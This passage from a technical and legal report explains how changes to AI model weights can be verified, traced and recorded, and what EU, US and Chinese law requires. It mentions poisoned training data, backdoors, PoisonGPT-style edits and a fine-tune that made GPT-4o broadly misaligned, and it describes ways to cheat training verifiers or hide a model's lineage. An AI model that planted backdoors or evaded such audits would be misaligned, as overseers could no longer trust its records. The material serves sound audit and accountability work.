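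### Attacks on the tolerance

Because of rounding, a verifier usually has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a cheat can exploit this. Suppose the verifier accepts any end weight within 0.01 of its own. The cheat adds 0.01 to the same weight in each of 100 segments, moving it by 1 in total. Every segment passes because the verifier starts each rerun from the cheat's own checkpoint. Xia and colleagues credit this objection to Fang, Jia and colleagues, who published *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* in 2023.

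Later designs try to repair the method. In *PoLO* (2025), the trainer embeds a chain of watermarks in the checkpoints, each linked to the one before. The verifier follows the chain back from the last checkpoint, so a forger would have to invent more than the most recent checkpoints.

Xia and colleagues remove the tolerance by making training deterministic and rejecting any rerun that differs by even a single bit. Every rerun matched exactly over 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a full trial, they trained an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and tampered with three of them, falsifying the loss for one, falsifying the update size for another, and skipping the third. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and stopped at the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the rerun's was about 0.085. The auditor also rejected the other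 two altered steps when the researchers targeted them for checking.

That audit took 145 seconds, or 40% of the time spent on training. The proportion would fall in a longer run, since ten checks take about as long whether the run has 100 steps or 100,000. Most of the developer's added time comes from making training deterministic, which slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% on texts of 512 tokens and by 50% on texts of 2,048. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

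The researchers also tried focusing checks on steps whose recorded loss or update size looked unusual. Compared with random checks, this cut the audit time by 49% when five steps had four times the proper learning rate, and by 67% when ten did. But skipped updates tended to look ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer in that case. The researchers used their knowledge of the tampering to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor could not do. Since the developer records the figures that guide the search and can smooth them, an auditor should keep a good share of the checks random.

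A passed audit shows that the checked steps match the sealed records, but not that the training data was harmless. A developer that openly lists a poisoned dataset and trains on it exactly as recorded will pass. The auditor needs the same type of chip and software as the developer, as well as access to the weights and training data, which many companies would refuse to give.

When two parties run the same training job and disagree about the result, a referee can use the method in *Verde* (2025) to find the step at which they diverged. Suppose the job has a million steps and each party hashes 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The parties rerun the 10,000 steps before that checkpoint, hashing every 100 steps, and the referee again finds the first mismatch. They then rerun the 100 steps before it, hashing every step. Each party repeats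 10,100 steps, about 1% of the job, and the referee has to examine only one step. The method requires running the whole job twice, which is reasonable for the bank's adapter but not for a frontier model.

### Proving which data went in

An investigator often cares more about whether the developer used undeclared data than about the arithmetic. One approach uses the traces that recent training data leaves in checkpoints, since a model briefly predicts an example better just after training on it. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that these traces can support a claim that the declared data was used, but do not rule out undeclared data.

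Liu and Sharma instead create a record at every step. Their software hashes the batch of data and the optimiser's state, and takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It adds each record to a signed chain and replays a random selection of steps to check them. Because the fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, a developer cannot easily insert an unrecorded update between them.

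The fingerprint is a set of weighted sums of the model's weights. For the spam filter, with weights of 0.8 and −1.5, one sum might be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −0.72. If someone lowers the first weight to 0.4, the sum changes to −0.96. To hide this, they must also raise the second weight to −1.2, which brings the sum back to −0.72. In a large model with many such sums, a change that leaves all of them intact must alter many weights, so a replay is more likely to detect it.

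In tests on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. An outsider can use the finished record to test whether a particular text, such as a question from a public benchmark, was in the training data. The method covers more kinds of false claim if the developer publishes its data as well as its weights.

The weak point of Liu and Sharma's scheme is the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume that the developer cannot imitate it, extract its code or modify it undetected. They have scrambled the code to make this difficult. That may be enough for a research leaderboard, one of the intended uses, but the assumption is harder to rely on when the developer is a large company that could lose a legal case.

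### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A developer that will not show its weights or data to an auditor could offer a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a calculation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of training covers every part of each training step, from the model's predictions to the change in its weights, and ties each step to data and weights the developer committed to.

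The difficulty is that proving how a model was trained takes a long time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists published figures for earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take about ten days. Checking the proof takes 0.13 seconds. Liu and Sharma mention a newer system that takes less than a second per step for a model of about the same size. If its proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a step for an 8-billion-weight model could still take up to 13 minutes.

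Adapters are the natural place to start because training them changes only a small set of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses adapters and also links its proofs to the origin of the data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a promising variant for investigators. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either and receive a proof with each answer. For example, a court might ask whether the training data included a certain novel and get a reliable answer without seeing the rest of the data. But ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a model with only 3.5 million weights.

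Liang and colleagues report much better figures, but their scheme proves a model's test score rather than its history. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scored on them. They estimate 131 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights by adding up measurements of the main operations. Although they call this a proof of training, it would be the same for two models with the same weights and completely different histories. A regulator could use it to verify a safety score without seeing the weights, but not to verify a change record.

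With secure hardware, an auditor would trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. A protected area of the processor, called an enclave, could run the training program and sign a statement containing the hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights. The auditor would also have to assume that nobody had broken into the enclave. Xia and colleagues describe a 2026 system, AFTUNE, that uses an enclave to help check a sample of the training steps and rebuilds the states in between from widely spaced checkpoints. Checking a sample seems more practical than protecting a whole run, because a large model trains on thousands of chips and each would need its own signed statement.

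| Method | What a pass shows | Main assumption | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Xia and colleagues) | The checked steps match the sealed records | The auditor has the data, checkpoints and matching hardware | 14 billion weights for replay, 7 billion for a full audit | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion weights |
| Proof of training data (Liu and Sharma) | The declared data produced the model, with no undeclared updates | The developer cannot subvert the signing program | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
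| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Kaizen) | The developer computed the step correctly | Standard cryptography | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model gets the stated score | Standard cryptography | 13 billion weights | About 131 seconds per proof |

For now, exact replay is the most useful of these methods for a fine-tune that took a few hours. Exact replay, proof of training data and step-by-step zero-knowledge proofs all need training records, such as the data and checkpoints. A proof of a score needs only the finished weights, but it cannot show where they came from. So none of these methods can trace the origin of a model already in circulation without records.

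### Reading descent from the weights

*modelDNA* cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. The site, which had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, once organised volunteers to fill in missing parent tags by hand. Casper and colleagues write that open models often pass through many stages of modification in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a fault.

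A tag can also be wrong. In September 2024, a model called Reflection-70B attracted attention as a breakthrough fine-tune, until people online compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims about it were unsupported. Nobody was responsible for checking, so the discovery depended on someone with the right skills having spare time.

Such comparisons work because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and ends up with very different ones, even with the same data and design. A common measure of resemblance is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by the vector lengths of both lists. The spam filter (0.8, −1.5) and its fine-tuned version (0.6, −1.5) have a cosine of 2.73/(1.70 × 1.62), or about 0.99. With millions of weights,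 unrelated models have cosines near zero because the positive and negative products cancel out.

modelDNA is a tool that does this and can be run by anyone on a laptop. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model that might take up 15 GB, and it always samples the same positions in each matrix, so any two models of the same shape can be compared directly. Besides the cosine, it compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, some small vectors that training barely changes, and the largest components of certain matrices. It combines these into a probability for each of 37 well-known base models.

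The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose makers had documented it. It also compared 107 unrelated pairs, and the highest probability it gave any of them was 0.66, below its 0.90 threshold for reporting a match. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in nine chance of making no errors on 107 pairs, and even a 1% error rate across Hugging Face would mean 29,000 false matches.

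In a separate test by its makers, modelDNA reported no match between SOLAR-10.7B and the model it descends from. SOLAR-10.7B's developers had extended that 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA can't yet align models of different depths. For a model with compressed 4-bit weights, modelDNA ranked the true parent first but didn't give a verdict.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

If someone has averaged several models together, an investigator may want to know the proportions as well as the parent models. Merging is mostly arithmetic on matching weights, so a sample of the merged model's weights is the same mixture of the matching samples from its parents. The tool can therefore work out the proportions from these samples.

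In the earlier spam-filter merge, for example, the base was (0.8, −1.5), the parents were (0.6, −1.5) and (0.8, −2.1), and the merge was (0.7, −1.8). Subtracting the base leaves changes of (−0.2, 0) and (0, −0.6) for the parents and (−0.1, −0.3) for the merge, which is half of the first parent's change plus half of the second's. Without the subtraction, the calculation would be unreliable for large models, because the parents share almost all of their weights with the base and look nearly identical.

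modelDNA calculated the proportions of a merge called Monarch-7B as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its author had published. For another merge, which used a different mixture in every layer, modelDNA's estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

However, the tool did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Two of the parent models had changed in very similar ways, and the merging method had dropped some of the changes at random, so adding more parents improved the fit by less than the tool's threshold. Its makers set that threshold high because an ordinary fine-tune can also look slightly like a mixture of related models.

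The tool's result depends on which candidates the investigator supplies. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, the tool gave Monarch-7B a weight of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one of them a weight of 0.44. An investigator who read that weight as part of a merge recipe would report a merge that never happened.

### Disguised and distant descendants

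Someone who has taken a model in breach of its licence may try to hide its origin by reordering the hidden units inside each block. The order of these units does not affect the model's outputs, but changing it moves the weights to different positions, so the cosine similarity between the model's weights and its parent's drops sharply.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply weight matrices together before comparing them, so the comparison is unaffected if a thief has shuffled or rescaled the hidden units. In each block, one matrix carries information into the hidden units and another carries it out. Shuffling the units rearranges both matrices, but the changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied. The changes also cancel if the thief doubles the weights going into a unit and halves those coming out.

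The product has another feature that would mislead a comparison. In trained models of this type, it tends to be unusually strong along its diagonal, whether or not the models are related. The researchers therefore subtract the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

The matrix R is M − (tr(M)/d)I, where M is the product, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is its number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −1), its diagonal entries average −2, so R has rows (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The lineage score is the cosine between two models' R matrices for each block, averaged over all blocks.

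In tests on small language models with about 30 million weights, all descendants scored at least 0.855, even after pruning removed 70% of their weights, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004. Among public models, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against its base. CodeLlama, which had much more training, scored only 0.336, but the highest score among seven unrelated models of the same design was 0.0004. Shuffling had no measurable effect on the scores.

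Seven unrelated models are weak grounds for an accusation, despite this impressive separation. The researchers call two models related if their score beats that of every unrelated model in the comparison. With seven unrelated models, the method formally guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. It also requires models of the same depth and width. Its score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. A dated signature in a transparency log could help establish the order.

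*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) describes a method meant to distinguish a model's parent from its grandparent. The method takes the difference between the supposed parent's and child's weights and adds it to the weights the parent started from. This produces a third model, which is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed. All three models answer the same prompts, and a small trained network is used to assess whether the answers of the child and the third model together account for the parent's.

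For models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the method recognised 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated pairs. For a smaller Qwen family, the figures were 99% and 1%. In image classifiers, scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and below 0.2 for most unrelated models, so the method can often expose a false claim to have made a model's direct parent. But it needs the parent's starting weights and, for training, labelled examples of related models.

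Distillation weakens the result considerably. When the researchers distilled stolen image classifiers into a different design, the method caught 76% of the best copies and 36% of the worst. They describe the first figure as almost perfect, which overstates it, since the method missed about a quarter of those copies. Comparisons that use only the weights can't detect distillation, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights.

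### When only the images are available

An adapter for an image model is often available only through a paid service, so an investigator sees only the images it produces. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) request 1,000 images from the service using a single prompt. For each image, they estimate the number of independent ways in which its nearest neighbours differ from it. The spread of these estimates is the model's signature, which they compare with signatures from the known base model. Like tests of language models through an API, this method examines the model's behaviour, not its weights.

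The researchers trained five adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tried to answer two questions. The first was whether a service was using some version of that model or an unrelated one. The signature's AUROC was 0.855, meaning that a randomly chosen adapter looked closer to the base than a randomly chosen unrelated model about 86% of the time. The second was whether the service was using the original or an adapted version. The AUROC for this question was 1.000, but the investigator needs an example of the kind of image the adapter was trained to make.

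The test misclassified an adapter for satellite images as an unrelated model, because training had changed it so much. It also wrongly classified an adapter for photographs of food as the unmodified base, probably because the base could already draw food well. Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the models the researchers treated as unrelated, looked like a relative, perhaps because it shared training data with the base. A company that used the same public dataset could therefore face a false accusation.

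### False accusations and missed descendants

modelDNA is designed on the principle that a false accusation is the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, and its thresholds are set accordingly. The risk was clear in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The tool now prints that range next to every score, and its strongest verdict is that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a given model.

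The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how the investigator found the suspect model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models descend from a stolen one, and the investigator tests them all with a method that detects 97% of descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the other models. The test will flag 97 descendants and 198 other models, so about two thirds of the matches will be false. If the investigator instead tests a single suspect, and other evidence already puts the probability of descent at 50%, a match raises it to about 98%.

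An investigator should set a low threshold for a match when a missed descendant could stay in service and continue to do harm, such as when a court has ordered a company to delete a model and everything derived from it, or when a widely used base model turns out to have a backdoor. The investigator should then treat each match as a reason to ask for records, and accept that many of the matched models will turn out not to be descendants. For a public claim of theft, the investigator should use a high threshold and at least two methods that rely on different evidence.

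Fingerprints also help catch false records. If the bank's change record gives 91be as the parent and the weights clearly match a different base model, the investigator knows the entry is wrong, even if its signatures are valid. If the weights do match 91be, most of the entry is still unconfirmed. The weights of two adapters may show that both came from the same base without showing which one the bank trained on dataset version 14. Comparing the models' activations might reveal that the training concerned mortgages, but not that 3,000 of the answers came from another model. No measurement of the weights could show that the bank wanted to fix wrong answers about early repayment fees, or that the head of mortgage lending had approved the adapter for only two weeks.

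## What AI laws require developers to record

As of December 2026, AI laws rarely require companies to record why they changed a model's weights or who approved the change. The laws described here require developers to document their models, test them and report serious incidents, but none requires a log entry for every change. Whether the laws cover a fine-tune, an edit, a deletion or a merge usually depends on how significant the change is or how much computing power it took.

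### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include how the current version relates to earlier ones, how the provider used or modified any pre-trained model, where the training data came from, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The provider must also describe "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its lifecycle".

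That phrase could cover all four kinds of change, but the Act does not define "relevant" or specify how detailed the description should be. The bank could write "March 2028: model updated to improve answers about repayment fees" and omit the parent's hash, the dataset version and the fall in its suitability score. Article 17 also requires procedures for managing modifications, so the provider at least needs a process for approving them. Article 18 requires it to keep the documentation for ten years after launch.

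Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. These logs record how people use a system, such as when each use of a remote identification system began and ended and which database it searched. The provider must keep the logs for at least six months. They can help an investigator find when a system's behaviour changed, but Article 12 does not specifically require them to include a hash of the model's weights.

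None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement was partly due to delays in writing technical standards.

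Systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose the bank launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and fine-tunes it in January 2028. The bank must comply with all the high-risk rules if the fine-tune is a significant design change, and with none of them otherwise. The best evidence of whether the change is significant would be a record of the fine-tune with tests from before and after, but the Act does not require the bank to keep one while the system is exempt. A company that wants to stay exempt also has an incentive not to examine too closely what its update changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

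The 2026 amendments also make some training data harder to preserve. Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if they have no adequate alternative. They must record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An investigator who later suspects that the correction caused a new fault will therefore be unable to inspect the data. As with other deleted data, the developer should at least keep a keyed hash and a general description.

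### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the large language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider must document the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and keep that documentation up to date for the model's lifetime. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

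Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Many of the fine-tunes and merges on Hugging Face could qualify, and their lineage is often the hardest to trace.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text, which requires signatories to update a model's documentation when relevant details change and to keep previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's launch. This duty covers only the documentation, so a signatory could delete every old checkpoint and still comply.

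The ten years also run from the model's launch, no matter how late the update comes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, notes that a model remains the same model when its original provider fine-tunes it. If a company launches a model in September 2026 and substantially retrains it in September 2034, it has to keep the documentation from before the retraining for only two more years.

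Another measure requires signatories to protect documentation from "unintended alterations". This wording covers accidental changes and probably changes by intruders, but it's less clear that it covers a manager who deliberately rewrites an entry. The Code encourages signatories to follow established technical standards, but it doesn't require a hash chain or an outside copy of the latest hash.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and to keep them for at least ten years after launch. They must also track key decisions about systemic risk, but they need not compile this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. This saves work, but it also lets a company assemble its account of a decision after something has gone wrong.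 Such an account would be less trustworthy than a record made at the time of the decision.

The Code does require change logs for two documents, the company's general safety framework and the safety report on each model. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that each update to the framework needs a reason, a version number and a date. Under Measure 7.6, further training that materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies can require an update to its safety report. The company must finish that update before it releases the changed model. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a record of changes to the model itself, and it would probably cover a major fine-tune but not an edit that replaces one chancellor's name with another's.

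It is less clear how far the rules extend to models that a company never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A research model that helps build the next chatbot might meet that test, but a discarded experiment probably would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

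### The one-third threshold

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for this at modifications that use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company above the threshold has to document only its modification, including the changes it made and the new data it used. A change record contains roughly the same information, but few companies that modify models will reach the threshold.

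Suppose the bank's supplier trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

One third of this, the threshold, is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The bank trained its adapter on 12,000 examples, going through the full set three times. At 1,000 tokens per example, that is 36 million tokens and about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is almost 139,000 times higher.

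A company that modifies a model may be unable to estimate how much computing power the original took. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the company should then use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For the bank, the second threshold applies. It is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the real one, and the bank would still be far below it.

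The main criticism is that computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance practitioners, argue that changes that take little computing power can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. They report that the AI Office acknowledged this limitation when it consulted on the guidelines. Some of them sell compliance services and so benefit when companies worry about the rules, but the experiments described earlier support their argument. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples, half as many as the bank used. An edit like the one in PoisonGPT takes almost no computing power. Merging two models also takes very little, however much it took to train them.

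For deletions, the threshold can perversely require documentation of the most reliable method while exempting less reliable ones. Retraining an open model from scratch without certain data would far exceed the threshold. A brief approximate method would stay far below it, even though quantisation or further training often reverses such deletions.

The guidelines also leave open whether the computing power used for successive changes should be added together, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. If a company fine-tunes a model four times, each time with 10% of the original computing power, every update is below the threshold but the total is above it. Using the total would be more sensible because users experience the combined effect of the updates, but the company could calculate it only if it had recorded the computing power used for each one.

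The guidelines that set the threshold are not binding, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small fine-tune that removed a powerful model's safeguards might therefore qualify even below the threshold. Endal and his co-authors say companies can either document every adaptation or document only those that clearly alter the model's behaviour or risk, or that pass the threshold. Documenting every adaptation is safer, since a company often can't tell whether a change was significant until it has tested the result and compared it with the parent model.

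The table gives a plausible reading of these duties. Courts could read some of them differently.

| EU duty | Fine-tune | Edit | Deletion | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant |
| Event logs for high-risk systems | No | No | No | No |
| General-purpose documentation, original provider | If it makes the documentation out of date | Rarely | If it changes the description of the data or training | Probably |
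| General-purpose documentation, another company | Rarely | Almost never | Only if it retrains most of the model | Almost never |

### Preserving evidence after an incident

An update made after an incident can destroy the best evidence of its cause. Article 73 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, partly addresses this. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system during that investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It must also report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

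The rule requires the provider to give notice but not to get permission, and it concerns alterations made as part of an investigation. In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the old weights the next day. ChatGPT was not a high-risk system, but a provider that made similar changes to one could argue that it was stopping the harm rather than investigating it, so the rule did not apply. Providers should not have to leave a dangerous model running, so the best course is to save the weights, prompts, settings and recent logs before the rollback. Staff can then experiment on a copy without altering the original.

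It is doubtful whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not expressly postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also suggests a later start, because it applies to the whole regulation except the bans on certain practices. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but had not finalized it by late July 2026.

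General-purpose models with systemic risk have their own incident rules. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the company must also submit a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. A training change could be one of those factors, though the Code does not mention it specifically.

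The company must keep the relevant information it gathers for at least five years. The safest reading is that this includes the weights involved, but the company could argue that its logs and analysis are enough. The Code's incident commitment has no equivalent of Article 73's rule on alterations, so the company could retrain the model while still investigating it.

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group also makes the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions that include some systems used by banks and the police. The Office can order the company to retain all data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. The Office's officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff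 and seal rooms or files.

An order like this can preserve only records that still exist. The AI Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a high-risk system's event logs must be kept for only at least six months. If a fault is discovered after a year, the AI Office may still be able to fine the company but may be unable to establish which requests triggered the fault.

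### Evidence in claims for damages

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives companies a financial reason to keep records. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

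Suppose an AI system controls a flat's electric heaters. After an update, it leaves one on all night, and the heater starts a fire. The tenant has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 9, if the tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. This might include the change record for the update, the test results and the previous weights. According to the directive's recitals, the company may also have to compile or sort existing information into a new document.

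If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The tenant still has to prove the damage, and also that the defect caused it, unless the damage is typical of the defect, in which case the court presumes the causal link. The company can rebut either presumption. It could, for example, run the old and new versions on the heater's data from that night and show that both would have switched it off.

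The directive doesn't specify which records a company must create, and a company cannot disclose a checkpoint it deleted years ago. But if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the tenant has shown to be likely. A company without its old weights and test results would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

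The directive's recitals treat a substantial software update as a new product from the day the company makes it. A system launched in 2025 could therefore come under the directive through a fine-tune in 2027. The change record would help show when the fine-tune happened and how much it changed the system. A company that substantially modifies another company's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, can also become liable as a manufacturer.

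A customer who took out an unsuitable mortgage on the bank's advice could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced similar disclosure rules for claims based on a company's fault involving high-risk AI, but the Commission dropped it in 2025. The customer would have to rely on national law and banking rules.

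### The United States and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would not cover the bank, because a company has to use that much computing power itself.

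Developers covered by the law must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could define "substantial" so narrowly that no edit, deletion or merge qualifies. But it must publish its criteria and follow them, so an investigator can at least check its decisions against them.

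SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by staff or outsiders. Developers must report unauthorised modification of weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury. If an employee secretly inserted a backdoor and colleagues removed it before anyone was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this rule. This is a serious weakness, because a case caught early is more likely to leave good evidence of how the employee did it.

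The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a stricter record-keeping rule. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the results for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which laws based only on training compute can miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on SB 53.

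At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could improve change records considerably if they required companies to log every modification of a deployed model and regularly give the auditor the log's latest hash. Without such a requirement, an auditor might review a company's policies without checking which weights the company was running.

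China addresses updates more directly in its 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services, under which providers must repeat their security assessment after an important model update. This could cover any of the four kinds of change, though the requirements set no threshold for importance. A new assessment would show how the updated model behaved in the tests, but an investigator would still need the change record to learn how the provider altered the model.

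### Objections about burden and trade secrets

Developers object that documentation takes staff time and that rules written for large companies are too heavy for small ones. EU lawmakers partly accepted this in their 2026 amendments. They acknowledged that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, mainly because standards and national authorities were late. They also extended a simplified form of technical documentation for high-risk systems to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

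The objection is weaker for change records. Endal and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, find the documentation duties for general-purpose models manageable and note that companies usually need the same information for other purposes. In one of their cases, a firm that built chatbots on GPT-4 concluded that it was not the model's provider but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Software can fill in most of a change record, as in the example of the bank's adapter, so staff mainly have to write down the reason and the approval. A developer that tries 200 merges in an afternoon could reasonably log them all automatically and write a full record only for the one it releases.

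The other main objection concerns trade secrets. When Google signed the Code in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. A full change record could help a competitor because it would show which data, rewards and settings had worked. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Most of these laws protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the records. Under the Code, the AI Office sees the documentation only on request and must keep it confidential. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider trade secrets and lets them restrict access to evidence. SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. SB 53's rule is a good model for change records because it protects trade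 secrets while preserving the evidence.

Records can leak despite confidentiality rules, and the risk grows as more agencies and experts hold copies. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the full records itself, giving the regulator only the log's latest hash, and disclosing the relevant entries with inclusion proofs if an incident occurs.

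## Change records in medicine, banking and vehicles

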